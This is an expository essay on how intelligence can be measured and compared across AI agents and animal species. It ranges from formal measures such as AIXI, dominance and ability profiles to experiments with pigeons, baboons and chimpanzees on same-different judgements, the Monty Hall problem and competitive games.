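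A bad reference machine can also make AIXI behave badly. For example, it can make AIXI nearly certain from the start that all rewards will stop if AIXI departs from a particular routine. AIXI then keeps to the routine and never learns that the rewards would continue without it. If the routine predicts only every third digit of a binary sequence correctly, AIXI gets a third of the digits right, while guessing by coin toss would get half right on average.

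Leike and Hutter built these machines to cause problems for the measure, and they call them unnatural. Legg and Hutter had already admitted that rankings can change with the reference machine, but they expected little change among highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. They may be right, but nobody has found a mathematical test for which machines are natural. One can require a short translator between the chosen machine and a trusted one, but then somebody has to choose the trusted machine, and that requires judging which tasks matter more.

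### Ranking without weights

One way to avoid that judgement is to rank two agents only when one dominates the other, meaning that it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. Suppose agent C scores 0.95, 0.8 and 0.3 in the three environments. C dominates A, so it would rank above A under any positive weights. C does not dominate B, which scores higher in the third environment, and neither A nor B dominates the other.

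Dominance is the best evidence that one agent is more intelligent than another on the chosen tasks, but it seldom holds. If each of ten tasks were equally likely to favour either agent, independently of the others, one agent would win all ten in only 1 comparison out of 512. Abilities often go together, which improves the odds, but a single task can still prevent dominance. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) gives the example of Clark's nutcracker, a bird that remembers thousands of places where it has stored seeds. Most people would probably lose to it at that task, so they wouldn't dominate it even if they won every other task.

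One agent dominates another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. No agent dominates another when the comparison covers all computable environments. Leike and Hutter prove this by taking a situation in which two agents act differently and constructing an environment that leads both agents there and from then on rewards only the one that would otherwise have ranked lower. To rank agents by dominance, a judge has to leave some tasks out, which is the same as giving them a weight of zero.

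Being undominated is therefore also a low standard. No agent dominates AIXI, but *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car that AIXI was driving. A driving system with built-in knowledge of roads would do much better on Earth, but it doesn't dominate AIXI because it would do worse in environments unrelated to driving.

### Efficiency at learning new skills

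Chollet agrees with Wang that skill is not intelligence. He objects to any measure that adds up skills, because a developer can give a program skill at almost any task by building in knowledge or supplying enough data. For example, OpenAI's program Five beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after playing the equivalent of 45,000 years of it. Within days of its public release, players below champion level found strategies that beat it reliably.

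He defines intelligence instead as efficiency in acquiring new skills over some range of tasks. The measure accounts for what a system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks differ from anything it has met. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice at tasks that neither could have known in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. Υ rewards fast learning to some extent, as does any score that counts performance from the first trial. But it doesn't adjust for built-in knowledge, so an agent that started with all the answers would score very well.

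This approach is appealing for comparing animals, which inherit very different amounts of knowledge, but it requires researchers to find out what each species inherits. A fair test of an octopus, for example, would need a list of what octopuses know from birth. Chollet suggests that a test for humans and machines should assume only what people know from birth: that the world contains lasting objects and agents with goals, plus a little arithmetic and geometry. He thinks that other species, especially other primates, share most of this knowledge, but he grants that psychologists have not settled even the human list.

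*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, suggests that learning efficiency may be only part of what people mean by intelligence. An agent that has excellent skills but learns nothing further would rate as poorly on Chollet's measure as on Wang's.

Chollet also rejects Legg and Hutter's aim of one absolute scale. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but when psychologists asked for the longest route instead, they did worse than a very simple rule. People can also hardly navigate in four dimensions. He concludes that human intelligence is specialised and that researchers should measure intelligence over the tasks that matter to humans. This is reasonable for building humanlike machines, but it would bias a comparison between humans and crows, because the tasks would be chosen for their importance to humans.

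### Profiles of ability

Hernández-Orallo's more recent work measures abilities separately. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2025) rates each test question on 18 scales according to how much of each ability or kind of knowledge it requires, from 0 for none to 5 or more. In one well-known puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. This might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A system's level on each scale depends on how well it answers questions at each level of demand.

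The resulting profile can predict which tasks a system will fail. If there were only four scales, for example, a system at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail a task that demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the task demands level 4 on the second scale and the system is only at level 2. An average score can't be used this way. The language model DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems, but we can't tell from that figure which problems it would get wrong.

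One of the scales measures volume, because test designers can make a test harder by adding questions, without requiring more ability. Someone who gets each simple addition right 95% of the time will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time.

Unlike the usual measure of difficulty, ratings of what a question demands also don't depend on who took the test, which matters a great deal when testing other species. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) explains that in standard test theory, a question's difficulty is roughly the level of ability at which a test-taker has an even chance of getting it right. Testers have to estimate that level from people's answers.

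Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, also object to averages, because a system that fails only trivial tasks can have the same average as one that fails only the hardest. Following earlier work by Hernández-Orallo, they measure an agent's generality as 1 divided by the spread of its successes over levels of difficulty. By this formula, an agent that solves everything up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder has a generality of about 1.2, while one that solves everything up to difficulty 10 has about 0.1. Because the formula measures how tightly an agent's successes are grouped, an evaluation also has to report how hard a task the agent can solve.

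For the question of degree or kind, profiles have an advantage over totals because they show when an ability is missing. Suppose agent A's success in the third environment falls from 0.2 to 0. With the original weights, its total drops only from 0.525 to 0.5, which looks like a slight difference of degree even though A now lacks that ability altogether.

The profiles have so far covered only 15 language models, and five of the scales concern branches of human knowledge, so the profiles would need major changes to work for crows. They also can't rank every pair of agents. When each agent scores higher than the other on at least one scale, the judge has to decide how to weight the scales or leave the two unranked.

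### One scale or many

Oldenburg and colleagues call the two sides of the present dispute realists and pluralists. Realists hold that intelligence is a single capacity by which all intelligent systems can be ranked. Pluralists think that there are many capacities with no common measure, and that it therefore makes no sense to ask whether an octopus is more intelligent than an elephant.

The realists' best argument is that different systems can solve the same problem by different means. A desert ant gets home by keeping track of how far and in what direction it has walked, while a person in a forest looks for landmarks. Realists say both are looking for a good route under uncertainty, much as two very different computers can sort the same list. If they are right, it is fair to compare how close the ant and the person come to the best solution, even if they work very differently inside.

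Pluralists answer that the shared problem exists only in the observer's description. The ant's method would fail in a forest, and landmarks are no help in a featureless desert. Each method suits the habitat of the animal that uses it, and there is no neutral environment in which to compare them. Adding up results from the desert and the forest assumes that the two are comparable, which is what the realist was supposed to show. Leike and Hutter's result gives this argument some mathematical support, because even the most careful attempt at neutral weights left the ranking dependent on an arbitrary choice.

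Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that pluralism also has a drawback. If each species can be judged only in its own surroundings, every surviving species counts as intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes one from another.

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, argues for a common definition on practical grounds. People already compare themselves with AI systems, and they will mislead each other if "intelligent" means one thing for a person and another for a program. Chen follows the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who judged scientific definitions by how satisfactory they are rather than by whether they are true. A definition should stay close to ordinary usage but can depart from it when that helps science, as when zoologists stopped counting whales as fish. Chen proposes that intelligence combines the ability to predict the future accurately with the ability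 to benefit from those predictions. This could well be a good definition, but it does not specify how to weight different tasks. If one agent is better at predicting the weather and another at predicting what its rivals will do, we still have to decide which ability counts for more.

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the claim that intelligence is a single capacity with the claim that performance can be given a single score. Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well tend to swim well too, so testers could work out a useful general fitness score. But the score would apply only to human bodies on Earth, and even the fittest person could not survive on the surface of Venus. Similarly, a general score for a stated list of tasks can be meaningful without measuring a single capacity in the agent.

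The pluralists are right that no neutral scale covers every environment, but an ant and a person can still be compared on a particular task. Both can try to reach the same spot across open desert, for example, and an observer can see which of them gets there. However, nobody can justify saying that one is more intelligent than the other without giving a list of tasks and their weights, unless one of them dominates on every list that anyone thinks reasonable.

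## How to compare species fairly

A comparison between species can be unfair even if the tasks are agreed on. If a dog wants the food at the end of a maze and a cat doesn't, the dog may score higher only because it is hungrier.

### Why a failed test proves little

An animal can fail a test even when it has the ability being tested. *Vertebrate Intelligence* (Thomas, 1986) separates what an animal can learn from how it performs. Performance also depends on whether the animal can see or smell the cues, make the movements the task requires, and care about the reward.

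Thomas illustrates this with a 1954 study by Harold Fink, who tested 50 college students, 45 turtles and tortoises, 20 rats, about ten each of pigs, dogs, cats and chickens, one goat and one rabbit. Each had to learn the way to the end of one alley of a maze, then a second, a third and a fourth. Fink tried hard to make the comparison fair by measuring how fast the animals ran and giving the turtles 30 minutes per trial and the dogs 1.3. But a turtle that takes many minutes to reach the food has to connect it with a turn it made long before, and animals learn such connections more easily when the events are close together in time. Fink also fed each animal its whole daily ration in the maze, although rats nibble all day and dogs eat most of their food at once. The students wore blindfolds, traced a version of the maze with a finger, and got no food.

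The students came first, and the eastern painted turtles finished ahead of the rats, the rabbit and the cats. Since every species eventually learned all four alleys, Thomas thinks nobody can tell whether the order reflects intelligence or something else. He recommends asking only whether an animal can learn a task under conditions that suit it, not how many trials it needs. His own squirrel monkeys took about 400 trials on a kind of problem that students mastered in about 34, and he declined to call the students smarter on that evidence. His rule prevents many false conclusions, but it would also hide some real differences of degree, because learning faster is one way of having more of an ability.

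### Morgan's canon and Clever Hans

Researchers can also give an animal too much credit. In 1894 the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now called Morgan's canon, that nobody should explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough. Mivart had used much the same rule against Darwin's claims about monkeys. Morgan had watched his fox terrier, Tony, learn to open the garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Tony used to push his head between the railings in various places, and one day he happened to do it under the latch. He needed many more attempts before he went straight to the right spot. A visitor who hadn't seen him learn might have thought that he understood latches.

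The canon is a rule about evidence, and the simplest explanation of an action can still be false. Morgan later added that the canon does not rule out a higher faculty when there is independent evidence that the animal has one. The canon also assumes that mental processes have a known order from low to high. Leadbeater and Thornton (2025), in *Selection shapes diverse animal minds*, object to ranking learning by association lowest, because much of the variety among animal minds comes from networks built out of such processes. A chimpanzee that cracks nuts with a hammer may have learned to value each step because it leads to the next, without remembering the whole sequence. It gets the nut either way, so its score by the functional definition is the same.

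Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin, became famous in 1904 for answering arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, believed he had taught Hans to calculate, and a committee of experts found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested Hans with questioners who did not know the answer, and Hans nearly always failed. Hans also did badly when he could not see the questioner. Pfungst discovered that people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof and straightened a little when the count reached the right number, at which point Hans stopped tapping.

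Hans was very good at using people's posture to earn carrots, but he could not do arithmetic. To avoid mistaking one skill for the other, researchers now keep the animal's handler from knowing the right answer, or have a computer run the test with nobody in view.

### Varying the conditions and matching experience

No one can make a goldfish exactly as hungry as a rat. The psychologist M. E. Bitterman therefore suggested testing both species when they are very hungry, moderately hungry and barely hungry. If the rats do better at every level, hunger is probably not the reason for the difference. According to Macphail's *The comparative psychology of intelligence* (1987), Bitterman wanted to know whether the same changes affect each species in the same way, rather than which species makes fewer errors.

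Bitterman's best-known task was reversal learning. An animal learns that the left-hand panel gives food and the right-hand one does not. The experimenter then swaps them, and swaps them again each time the animal has learned the new rule, about 20 times in all. Some animals relearn faster with each swap, as if they had come to expect it. Thomas reports that in Bitterman's early results monkeys, rats and pigeons improved whether the cue was the panel's position or its appearance. Turtles improved only with position, and fish with neither. These results suggested a difference in kind between classes of vertebrates, but by 1975 further experiments had found some improvement in reptiles and fish with both kinds of cue.

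An animal's life before a test can also affect its result. In *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, the psychologists Leavens, Bard and Hopkins criticise the many studies that compare captive apes with children from Western industrial societies. A four-year-old has spent years with adults who point at things, hand over toys and praise right answers, and may already go to nursery school. An ape in a laboratory or zoo may have had very little of this. During the test, the child often sits next to the experimenter while the ape watches through mesh or a plastic panel. If the child is better at following a pointing finger, the cause could be the species, the upbringing or the procedure. Leavens and his colleagues point out that psychologists once made a similar mistake about human groups, when they took differences in preparation for intelligence tests to be inborn differences in intelligence.

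One remedy is to give both species the same upbringing. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in a young chimpanzee called Gua and raised her for nine months alongside their baby son. Gua learned to respond to many spoken phrases but never spoke. Upbringing therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole difference, although Gua may have failed to speak only because chimpanzees have poor control over their voices. The method is also biased, because a human home suits a human baby better than a chimpanzee.

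Researchers can avoid that bias by comparing apes with other apes. If apes raised among attentive people follow pointing much better than apes raised in cages, experience accounts for at least that much of the gap between caged apes and children.

### Macphail's null hypothesis

Macphail thought that psychologists had never shown any difference in intelligence among non-human vertebrates. He therefore proposed the null hypothesis that goldfish, pigeons and chimpanzees are equally intelligent, to be assumed until evidence overturns it. His explanation was that every animal, wherever it lives, needs to learn what causes what, and that forming associations between events may be enough for this. He thought people were more intelligent because they alone are born with a device for acquiring language.

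If Macphail was right, lampreys and apes do not differ in intelligence, and humans have something that every other vertebrate lacks entirely. Darwin, by contrast, thought the gap between lamprey and ape was wider than the gap between ape and human.

The history of reversal learning supports him, and so does some later work. Broom (2025), in *One Biology and the Status of Humans*, cites a review of experiments in which an animal sees a sample, waits, and then has to pick the matching item. The review covered mammals, birds and bees, and found no evidence that some species remember for longer than others. Monkeys and apes did no better than the rest. Zentall (2021), in *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, tested pigeons for several human abilities and biases, and each time found the ability or a similar bias. He treats the null hypothesis as a challenge to researchers to find the conditions under which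 an animal shows an ability.

One reply is that most experiments are too small to find a difference. Suppose that nine in ten animals of one species can learn a task and only six in ten of another can, and a researcher tests six of each. The less able species will do at least as well as the other about 17% of the time. A long record of studies that found no clear difference is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

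Critics also worry that nothing could refute the hypothesis, since its defenders can always blame a failure on the wrong cue or the wrong food. The complaint is fair if the defenders never say when they would give the hypothesis up. How hard it is to get a species to succeed is also evidence. If rats learn a task in the first apparatus anyone builds, and fish learn it only after researchers spend 20 years adjusting the apparatus, then rats probably have more of the ability or can use it in more situations.

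Some vertebrates do seem to differ. Leadbeater and Thornton describe almost 30 years of research indicating that harsh environments select for better spatial learning in chickadees, small birds that store food for the winter. Macphail could reply that this is a specialised adaptation, separate from general problem-solving. But if his defenders exclude every ability that varies between species from intelligence, the null hypothesis becomes true by definition.

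Finally, two species can pass the same test in different ways. *Columban Simulation Project 2.0* describes a programme that compared pigeons with primates on number and spelling tasks. The researchers looked for success on new items and for similar patterns in the details of performance, which are better evidence of a shared mechanism than success alone. In the number study, published in 2011, pigeons learned to peck groups of one, two and three objects in ascending order. They could then order pairs of new groups containing up to nine objects about as well as monkeys could. This result removes one supposed difference between pigeons and monkeys, though it doesn't show that they are equal in general.

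### Why there is no single ladder of minds

Living species are at the tips of a branching tree. A goldfish is not an ancestor of a rat, and the goldfish's lineage has been evolving for just as long as the rat's. Hodos and Campbell argued in 1969 that evolution provides no basis for the common picture of the animal kingdom as a ladder, with fish near the bottom and humans at the top, and Macphail agreed.

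Leadbeater and Thornton make this case again for minds, and they criticize Darwin's sentence about degree and kind. Darwin rejected the ladder for bodies but discussed animal minds in terms of how much they resemble the human one. Leadbeater and Thornton prefer to treat each lineage as having its own endpoint. *Heliconius* butterflies, for example, remember routes between widely spaced flowers and have a correspondingly enlarged brain region. They have better long-term visual memory than related butterflies but are no better at learning about smells.

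Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, think the ladder of species survives in the vocabulary of psychologists, who write about "higher" and "advanced" cognition although biologists don't write about higher locomotion. Similarly, people ask whether crows are feathered apes but not whether humans are wingless crows. Barton and Barrett also expect that the traits that make humans unusual are not the ones that distinguish other species from each other, so a scale built around human strengths may be useless for comparing a crow with an octopus.

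Their more radical claim is that senses and movement are part of intelligence, so researchers should not try to remove differences in them to reveal the intelligence underneath. Brain areas that process vision also take part in attention, working memory and judging number, so there may be no boundary between seeing and thinking.

This is a serious problem for anyone who claims that two species share a mental mechanism, but less serious for anyone comparing how well they do a stated task with stated information. The researcher still has to choose the question. If the question is how well animals find food at night, an owl's hearing should count in its favour. If it is how well they use a clue once they have it, every animal should get a clue it can perceive.

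The absence of an evolutionary ladder also doesn't rule out ranking species by intelligence. People can rank animals by weight without assuming that evolution aims to make them heavier. Macphail accepted that one species could reasonably be called more intelligent than another if it could solve a wider range of problems. But it would be wrong to assume that the more intelligent species' ancestors had once been like the other species, or that the two would rank in the same order on every task. For example, *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* reports that pigeons can learn to sort images of tissue into benign and malignant as accurately as experienced pathologists, and attributes this to a rather specific talent for recognising patterns.

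### Pigeons and people on the Monty Hall problem

Researchers can avoid using humans as the standard by scoring every species against the best response. The Monty Hall problem, for example, has a best response that most people get wrong. A player picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door that has no prize behind it and lets the player switch to the remaining door. The best response is to switch, because switching wins whenever the first pick was wrong, which happens two times in three.

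Herbranson and Schroeder (2010), in *Are Birds Smarter Than Mathematicians?*, gave six pigeons a version of the Monty Hall problem with three lit keys. A pigeon pecked one key, all three went dark for a second, and then its chosen key and one other lit up again. The key that stayed dark was never the winning one. The pigeon then pecked one of the two lit keys and got grain if it was the winning one. The pigeons switched keys on 36% of trials on the first day and 96% on the thirtieth. Six students did the same task on a touch screen for points. Over 200 trials, they switched on 57% of the first 50 and 66% of the last 50. Those final rates give normalised scores of about 0.93 for the pigeons and 0.31 for the students.

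The pigeons behaved as one would expect if each bird repeated whatever had brought it food, and they did not work out the probabilities. When Herbranson and Schroeder changed the rules so that staying won two times in three, six new pigeons learned to stay, switching on only 4% of trials by the fifteenth day. Students under the same rules were still switching on 28% of trials at the end. When both choices won equally often, one pigeon ended up always switching, most of the others nearly always stayed, and one never settled.

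Herbranson and Schroeder suggest that people do badly because they try to reason about the problem and wrongly conclude that the two remaining doors are equally good. The mathematician Paul Erdős rejected the correct answer until he saw a computer simulation. But Herbranson and Schroeder's explanation doesn't fit their students very well, because nobody had told the students that the computer never eliminated the winning square. Without that fact, they could not have worked out that switching was better, and had to learn it from wins and losses as the pigeons did. They seem to have learned something, since they ended close to probability matching, switching about as often as switching won.

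The pigeons were also hungry and had far more practice than the students. They had up to 100 trials a day and took 25 days on average to settle, while the students had 200 trials altogether. Herbranson and Schroeder reply that the students hardly changed after the first 50. That is some evidence that more practice would not have helped, but most of the pigeons' training came after their first 200 trials.

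Other pigeons have done less well. In *The Monty Hall dilemma in pigeons*, Stagner, Rayburn-Reeves and Zentall (2013) found that birds on a similar task switched on 62% of trials after 30 sessions and 79% after 70. When the first choice required 20 pecks instead of one, pigeons reached a 70% switching rate in an average of 6 sessions instead of 38.5, perhaps because the extra work helped them remember what they had chosen. In *Choice behavior of pigeons (Columba livia), college students, and preschool children*, Mazur and Kahlbaugh (2012) suggest that difficulty telling the two rates of reward apart is a major obstacle. Overall, the evidence suggests that well-practised pigeons can match or beat students who have had little practice, though the margin depends heavily on the procedure.

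Comparing animals with an optimum can also make them look more foolish than they are. Starlings will give up some food to find out early whether food is coming, even when they can't use the information. *Irrational choice and the value of information* argues that in the environment where starlings evolved, such information usually lets a bird change what it does next, but the experiment prevents this.

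### Chimpanzees and people in competitive games

In a competitive game, a player's best choice depends on what the opponent does. In *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions* (Martin, Bhui and colleagues, 2014), pairs of chimpanzees played a game in which each pressed left or right. The Matcher won if the two choices were the same, and the Mismatcher won if they differed.

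Game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither player can do better by changing only their own. Suppose the Matcher gets four pieces of apple for a match on the left and one for a match on the right, and the Mismatcher gets two pieces for any win. If the Mismatcher goes right 80% of the time, the Matcher can expect 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 pieces from going left and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 from going right, so it has no reason to prefer either side. If the Matcher goes right half the time, the Mismatcher can expect one piece from either side, so neither player can gain by changing and the two strategies form an equilibrium. Oddly, changing the Matcher's rewards changes how the Mismatcher should play.

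Six chimpanzees, in mother-offspring pairs, played three versions of the game. The theory predicted that the Mismatchers would choose the right-hand option 50%, 75% and 80% of the time, and the actual rates were 50%, 73% and 79%. Martin and colleagues also tested 16 Japanese students and 12 men from Bossou, a village in Guinea, on the third version. The people's choices differed from the equilibrium by about 13 percentage points on average, and the chimpanzees' by 2. The chimpanzees played many more trials, but their choices were still closer to the equilibrium when the analysis included only their first 400 trials, the number the students played.

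Martin and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees may be better than people at adjusting to a competitor, because they compete more in daily life and because human brains may have given up some older skills to make room for language. They admit that the two tests were not identical. The chimpanzees were relatives playing for food and had used touch panels for years. They also strongly favoured one side of the screen in a quarter of their sessions, which Martin and colleagues left out when comparing how fast each species learned.

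A player can also sometimes win more by departing from the equilibrium. Suppose the Matcher goes right 60% of the time. A Mismatcher who plays the equilibrium strategy of going right 80% of the time will win 44% of the rounds, while one who notices the pattern and always goes left will win 60%. Distance from equilibrium can therefore reflect good play against a weak opponent. A fairer score would compare each player's winnings with the most that player could have won against that opponent.

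Hachiga, Schwartz and colleagues (2019) report in *Like chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes), pigeons (Columba livia domestica) match and Nash equilibrate* that pigeons also reached the equilibrium in these games. Like many species, the pigeons followed the matching law, dividing their choices between options in proportion to the rewards they had received from each. A computer model that follows the same law also reached the equilibrium. If pigeons can reach it, chimpanzees don't need a special talent for competition to do so. People may not be at a general disadvantage, since *Game theory without theory* reports that both pigeons and people converged on the equilibrium in its experiments. It explains the results by reward alone.

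### Chimpanzees weighing evidence

*Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (Schleihauf and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda consider the strength of evidence. Food was in one of two boxes. A chimpanzee got a clue pointing to one box and chose, then got a clue pointing to the other and could choose again. Some clues were strong, such as seeing food inside, and others were weak, such as hearing something rattle.

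Made-up numbers can illustrate the best response. If seeing food is right 95% of the time, it gives odds of 19 to 1 in favour of that box. If a rattle is right 80% of the time, it gives odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the other. Together they give odds of 19 to 4, or a probability of about 83%, in favour of the box where the chimpanzee saw food, so that box is the best choice whichever clue comes first. A chimpanzee that always trusted the latest clue would choose the other box when the rattle came second, and one that never changed its mind would do so when the rattle came first.

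The chimpanzees tended to change their choice when the second clue was stronger than the first and to keep it when it was weaker, as a formal model of rational belief revision predicts. A simpler explanation is that they trust their eyes more than their ears, so further experiments tested whether they were tracking the evidence itself. For example, when the experiments revealed that an earlier clue had been misleading, such as a rattle made by a stone, the chimpanzees took this into account. Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees can reflect on their evidence. The choices are good evidence that chimpanzees respond sensibly to conflicting clues, but weaker evidence for conscious reflection, because an animal could adjust how much each clue attracts it without thinking about evidence.

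### Ayumu and the numerals

In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa of Kyoto University reported that a young chimpanzee called Ayumu did better than university students on one memory task. Five numerals appeared at random places on a screen, and white squares then covered them. The player had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals underneath. When the numerals were visible for only 210 milliseconds, too short to look around the screen, Ayumu still got about 80% of trials right, while the students' accuracy fell to about 40%.

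Matsuzawa proposed that human ancestors lost this kind of memory as their brains made room for language. But Ayumu had practised with numerals for a long time, unlike the students. After practice, two people tested by Silberberg and Kearns (2009) reached Ayumu's level. A year later, Cook and Wilson reported that two students with enough practice did substantially better than he had. Ayumu was also an exceptional chimpanzee. His mother, Ai, had even more experience with numerals, but her accuracy fell at short exposures much as the unpractised students' did.

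In a harder version with nine numerals, the other eight disappear as soon as the player touches the lowest. Martin and colleagues report that Ayumu, aged five and a half, got more than 80% of these trials right and took an average of 0.67 seconds to touch the first numeral. They wrote in 2014 that no person had been shown to match his speed and accuracy. This may be a real difference between chimpanzees and people, or at least between Ayumu and people, but the five-numeral version also seemed to show a difference until people practised it.

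## How to test for a difference in kind: reasoning about abstract relations

If people still outperform other animals after every species has had a fair test, the difference may be one of kind. The debate over abstract relations that Penn and colleagues started in 2008 shows how experiments can test for such a difference and how easily they can mislead.

### What people are supposed to have

Penn and colleagues accept that scrub jays remember what food they hid, where and when, and that fish can work out which of two rivals is stronger by watching them fight others. They think animals of many species learn relations they can perceive, and use this knowledge flexibly even when the things involved are out of sight. But they argue that only people reinterpret these relations in terms of abstract roles, analogies and hidden causes.

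"John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" have the same two roles, the one who loves and the one who is loved, but different people fill them. Mothers don't all look alike, and neither do lovers or tools, so anyone who groups them correctly must be thinking of the role. An analogy matches roles across situations that look different. For example, preschool children understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse. Hidden causes, such as gravity and beliefs, can never be seen. Penn and colleagues accept that animals can learn about a cause that is only temporarily out of view.

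They compare minds with a physical symbol system, a term from the computer scientist Allen Newell. Such a system builds complex expressions from separate symbols and applies rules that depend only on how the symbols are arranged. For example, if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, it can conclude that A is taller than C, whatever the letters stand for. People approximate such a system imperfectly, and animals approximate it much less closely.

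This is why Penn and colleagues call the gap a difference in degree. They explain in a note that all similarities and differences in biology are ultimately a matter of degree, and that by "discontinuity" they mean a significant gap between the abilities of people and those of every other living species. The psychologist Gordon Burghardt replied that Darwin could have accepted this. Burghardt borrowed an example from the philosopher Mortimer Adler, in which ice and water really are different but the temperature that separates them varies smoothly. On Burghardt's interpretation, the thesis uses the threshold reading of "kind".

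That fits the word "degree", but Penn and colleagues also argue for a difference in kind. They think animals have some features of a symbol system but show no sign of others, such as keeping a role separate from whoever fills it. They doubt that a larger brain or more processing capacity would be enough to produce the missing features, and suggest that evolution added a new system on top of the one we share with other animals. In their view, people have a mechanism that other living species lack, much as a motorcycle has wheels and brakes like a bicycle but also has an engine.

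### Same, different and varied

In a same-different test, an animal sees two items and responds one way if they match and another way if they don't. Parrots, dolphins, baboons and pigeons have all learned to do this.

In a relational matching test, an animal sees a sample pair and must choose another pair whose members are related in the same way. If the sample is AA, it should choose BB over CD, and if the sample is EF, it should choose GH over JJ. The correct pair shares no items with the sample, so the animal can't succeed by looking for a familiar item. The psychologist David Premack at first reported that only chimpanzees trained to use a symbol language passed either test. But three orangutans and a gorilla later passed a relational matching test without symbol training.

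Many psychologists concluded that these animals understood sameness. Penn and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation, in which the animal judges how varied each display looks. It then needs only a rule such as "if the sample has little variety, choose the display with little variety".

Entropy is one way to measure variety. If *p* is the share of a display taken up by each type of icon, then

entropy = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

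and the unit is the bit. When all the icons are identical, *p* is 1 and the entropy is 0. When all 16 are different, each type has a share of 1/16 and contributes 4/16 of a bit, which makes 4 bits in total.

| Display | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 2 or 16 identical icons | 0 bits |
| 2 different icons | 1 bit |
| 4 different icons | 2 bits |
| 8 copies of one icon and 8 icons that all differ | 2.5 bits |
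| 16 different icons | 4 bits |

An animal with a strict idea of sameness would class the fourth display with the last, because neither display's icons are all the same, whereas an animal that judges variety would find the fourth less clearly different. In *Same-different conceptualization by baboons (Papio papio)*, Wasserman, Fagot and Young trained six baboons to tell 16 identical icons from 16 different ones, then showed them mixtures. The baboons' responses depended strongly on how varied the mixture was, and entropy described them better than several rival measures did. When Wasserman and colleagues blurred the icons or shifted them out of line, they found no evidence that the baboons were judging how orderly the displays looked.

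Fagot, Wasserman and Young, in *Discriminating the Relation Between Relations* (2001), applied the same idea to relational matching. Two baboons and two people learned to match displays of 16 pictures, and the baboons could still do it when the samples contained new pictures. When the researchers cut the sample from 16 pictures to 2, the people did about as well as before. The baboons did as well as before when the two pictures were the same, but fell to chance when they were different.

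Entropy explains this lopsided result. Two identical pictures have 0 bits of entropy, the same as 16 identical pictures. Two different pictures have only 1 bit, while the "different" samples in training had 4. If the choice displays still contain 16 pictures, a baboon that picks the one closest in entropy should get nearly every "different" trial wrong, because 1 is closer to 0 than to 4. The baboons were right about half the time, as if 1 bit was close to the boundary they had learned between low and high variety. According to Penn and colleagues, baboons could do the task with samples of three or four items, which have about 1.6 and 2 bits when the items are all different.

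This is much better evidence than a simple failure, because the baboons went wrong where the simpler explanation predicted they would. However, it comes from two baboons and two people. People are also affected by how varied a display is, though most sharply distinguish no variety from any variety. Fagot and colleagues concluded that detecting entropy may underlie judgements of same and different, and that people may use additional processes.

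Another experiment that Penn and colleagues discuss ruled out visual variety as the cue. Baboons had to judge two objects "same" if both were food or neither was, regardless of appearance. They succeeded, but they needed an average of 14,576 more trials to get 80% right with new pairs, even after passing an ordinary same-different test and learning to sort objects into food and non-food. A person who already understood "same" could presumably apply the idea to the new task much faster. So baboons can learn a sameness rule that isn't based on appearance, but they don't seem to connect it easily with the one they already know.

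### Analogies and hidden causes

Penn and colleagues don't count relational matching as true analogy, because the two members of a pair have the same role. If A is the same as B, then B is the same as A, whereas a lock and a key have different roles. The only animal reported to have solved analogies involving different roles was a chimpanzee called Sarah, who in 1981 seemed to recognise that a padlock is to a key as a tin can is to a can opener. She also seemed to recognise analogies between shapes, for example that a large blue triangle is to a small blue triangle as a large yellow crescent is to a small yellow crescent.

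In 2001 researchers tested Sarah on shapes again and found that she was counting changes. She treated a change of colour and shape as equivalent to a change of size and shading, because each involved two changes. People would see these as different transformations, so the researchers could infer her method from her mistakes, as with the baboons. Her earlier success with locks and can openers might be genuine, but nobody has repeated it, and she already knew those objects very well. It is therefore weak evidence that chimpanzees in general can reason by analogy.

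To test for an understanding of hidden causes, researchers put food in a clear tube that has a hole in the bottom and a cup fixed below the hole. An animal has to push the food out with a stick without pushing it over the hole. Only one of four capuchin monkeys learned to do this, and it took about 90 trials. When the experimenters turned the tube so that the hole was on top and could not trap anything, the monkey still avoided it. Three of seven chimpanzees also solved the original version as adults, but none of the seven showed any sign of telling the two versions apart. Three-year-old children solve the original after a few trials.

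Once the hole is on top, the food comes out whichever way the monkey pushes it, so avoiding the hole works as well as ignoring it. The monkey's continued avoidance therefore doesn't prove that it misunderstood the hole, though Penn and colleagues treat it as proof. In a better test, the monkey would lose food if it kept to its old habit.

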